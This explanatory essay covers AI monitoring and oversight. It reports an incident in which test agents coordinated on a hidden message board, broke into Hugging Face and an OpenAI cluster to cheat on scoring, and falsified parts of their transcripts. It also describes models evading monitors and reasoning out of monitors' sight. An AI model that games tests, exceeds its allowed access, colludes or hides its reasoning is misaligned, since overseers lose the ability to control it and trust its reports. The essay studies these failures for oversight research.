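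A monitor's verdicts can also change what people believe about a model's abilities. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, its estimate of how long a task the model could complete depended heavily on how it scored detected cheating. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, though the higher figure is beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable. A monitor that missed most of the cheating would have moved the estimate towards the higher figure.

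### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat.

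METR and OpenAI agreed to leave the effectiveness of safeguards outside the investigation. What monitoring missed is therefore known mainly from the company's own account, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which gives this sequence:

| Date | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
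| 4–5 July | Agents' activity brought down an internal service | Security staff closed a known weakness and later rebuilt the service, then testing resumed |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board | No alert |
| 11–12 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | No alert |
| 19 July | Agents gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | A security alert led staff to investigate and begin stopping the tests |

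The monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on these tests. The tests also lacked other safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products, including an automatic reviewer of agents' actions. OpenAI later ran that reviewer on records of the incident, and it flagged many of the dangerous actions.

OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing, and some noted that it was probably unauthorised. But OpenAI made this estimate after the incident, when it had already used its investigation to improve the monitor's detection of these kinds of behaviour. A monitor tuned on a known incident should do well on that incident, but it is harder to know how well it would do on the next one.

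Someone would also have had to act on an alert. In late May, more than six weeks before the break-in, people saw both the message board and the internet access, but the warning did not reach the people who could have connected it with the later outage. In Ashby's terms, the organisation had the information but could not get it to whoever would choose a response. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Activity now stops by default when a reviewer cannot work out what is happening. If severe alerts are often false, this rule will cause many needless pauses. The company eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without human involvement.

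OpenAI now also requires monitors to read the reasoning in all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For models in its more capable Astra class, the requirement applies whenever they use tools.

The alert on 19 July came from cybersecurity monitoring, which had detected an unusual use of credentials. A model also set off a security alert at AISI when, facing an accidentally impossible task, it tried to reach the institute's testing infrastructure from outside. Inc. Russia quotes the technology blogger Simon Willison, who prefers detailed network logs and traditional analysis to AI monitors because a malicious model might suspect that another model is watching and try to deceive it. Network logs don't depend on an AI's judgment, but in OpenAI's case the alert came eight days after the first break-in at Hugging Face.

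### Why the investigators needed AI

METR sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to work at OpenAI for six days. They received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. Assuming an average of two million tokens, one person reading five tokens a second for 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 72 years to read them all.

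The investigators therefore had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using roughly $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI supplied. The agents managed trees of subagents, looked for patterns and picked out a small number of passages for people to inspect. They also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow and did not always highlight the most important findings. METR acknowledges that its staff had to defer substantially to the agents.

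Some of the agents' mistakes were discovered. One agent left out a large amount of data when it drafted a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most errors like these.

The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent in the attack had given a malicious submission a false, harmless-sounding description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked a second analysis agent to look again, it suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the submission. The second agent was the same kind of judge as the first, and it made the same error to a greater degree.

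GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, although another OpenAI model was responsible for most of the activity. This investigation therefore met the conditions for a non-circular amplifier poorly. Its conclusions were hard to check, and the analysts probably shared blind spots with some of the agents they studied. METR could not rule out that the analysts had lied to protect those agents. It saw no specific case of lying, but was not confident it would have noticed one.

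METR found some checks that required little trust in the analysts. To test whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They estimated that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The cases they found were small experiments and easy to spot, but a monitor that reads only an agent's own record still depends on that record being true.

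Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt told reporters that there was too much data for anyone to have made sense of the incident without AI, according to Inc. Russia. METR agrees that people alone could not feasibly have done a similar investigation in the time available. METR could perhaps have reduced the risk of shared errors by having another developer's model repeat part of the analysis, though models from different companies also share many mistakes.

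### Visible reasoning as a fading source

Much of the evidence in the Hugging Face case came from the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes while it works through a task. Inc. Russia quotes the head of a monitoring company, who considers this text the most reliable sign of trouble and compares it to malware that announces it is malicious.

Visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable source for monitors. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, December 2026) reports that the most capable models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and are better able to control what their reasoning shows when asked to. Monitors that see only actions are not an adequate replacement, since recent models got past one more often than earlier models did in a simulated test. AISI concludes that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

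The institute had anticipated some of this in May. For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, nonprofits and universities about how people audit, monitor and investigate AI systems and how that might change. Expert interviews can identify ways oversight could weaken, but they cannot measure how fast it is weakening. Taylor's personal view was that oversight was fairly decent at the time, because AI systems that deliberately did something bad could usually be caught through their reasoning or their own admissions. He also thought overseers might be playing on "easy-mode" compared with what was coming. AISI's work on cheating suggests that admissions are less reliable than this, at least for rule-breaking that models may not regard as wrong.

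Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that models' ability to reason without writing it down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. If that continues, general progress will make visible reasoning less informative, even if nobody trains a model to hide anything. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) described it as a better model that was also better at avoiding monitoring.

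OpenAI is putting much more computing power into monitoring chains of thought. That makes sense for current models, and its own account of the July incident suggests that wider monitoring would have helped. But recall can fall even at 100 per cent coverage if the chains of thought contain less evidence of misbehaviour. DeepMind expects this in its plan and calls for closer study of models' behaviour, and possibly of their inner workings, once visible reasoning is no longer enough. Goodfire argues that models' internal activity is harder to fake than their outward behaviour, but it sells tools for reading that activity, which is a reason to wait for independent tests.

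### Comprehension audits

The monitors described so far differ from the methods in most of the proofs and many of the experiments. Bodkin and colleagues write in their October 2026 paper on comprehension audits that there is no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory (one that develops the most capable models) using scalable oversight protocols in production.

Whether this is right depends on what counts as a scalable oversight protocol. If the term means debate, iterated amplification and similar schemes, the companies' accounts are consistent with the claim. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic describe filters, monitors and human review, none of which involves two AI systems arguing before a judge. But Bodkin and colleagues also quote a broad definition of scalable oversight, as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most relevant skills. Layered monitoring is at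 least an attempt to solve that problem. Bodkin and colleagues discuss such monitoring separately, under AI control, and accept that developers apply control techniques to running agents.

The claim also covers only documented uses, and companies publish little about how they train their models. A company might use AI critiques to help its human raters every day without saying so. The closest public example is probably CriticGPT, which OpenAI's researchers tried on real ChatGPT answers in an experiment. The claim is therefore a reasonable description of the public record, but weak evidence about what companies do internally. It does mean that the guarantees proved for debate cannot be assumed to cover the monitors that companies say they use.

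Bodkin and colleagues worry more about work that arrives too fast for anyone to read than about work that is too difficult for experts. They cite Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development in August 2026. Anthropic defines an AI as leading a task when it completes most of the work from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. The person can do all of that without understanding the result. They also find that in leading open-source AI projects, the volume of code has grown while human reviewers write fewer comments per line. Comments are only a rough measure of attention, and open-source projects may differ from private laboratories.

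Their remedy is the comprehension audit, in which people explain their work to independent auditors without AI help. The auditors might pick a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to how a model is trained. No single person has to know everything, as long as somebody on the team knows each key aspect.

The team has to understand a contribution's design, process and behaviour thoroughly, but only has to be familiar with its main findings and the analysis of its results. It does not have to explain why a model behaves as it does more deeply than the field can. A failed audit holds up the work and any release that depends on it. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its authority to release anything and have to withdraw affected releases. Teams can appeal.

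Audits could also improve work that no auditor examines. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more carefully and showed less automation bias.

Random sampling is better at catching widespread failures than isolated ones. Suppose a laboratory makes 200 contributions in a quarter and auditors examine 20 at random. If there are 10 contributions that nobody understands, the auditors have about a 66 per cent chance of finding at least one, but if there is only one, the chance falls to 10 per cent. Auditors may be more likely to find the failures that matter most if they choose important contributions to examine.

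The ban on AI help applies to the meeting, so a team could still have an AI explain the work beforehand. If the explanation leaves out a flaw, the team may give a fluent and mostly correct account of work it has never checked. Auditors could guard against this by asking team members to predict what a piece of code will do and then running it, which tests their understanding against the code's actual behavior rather than the AI's explanation.
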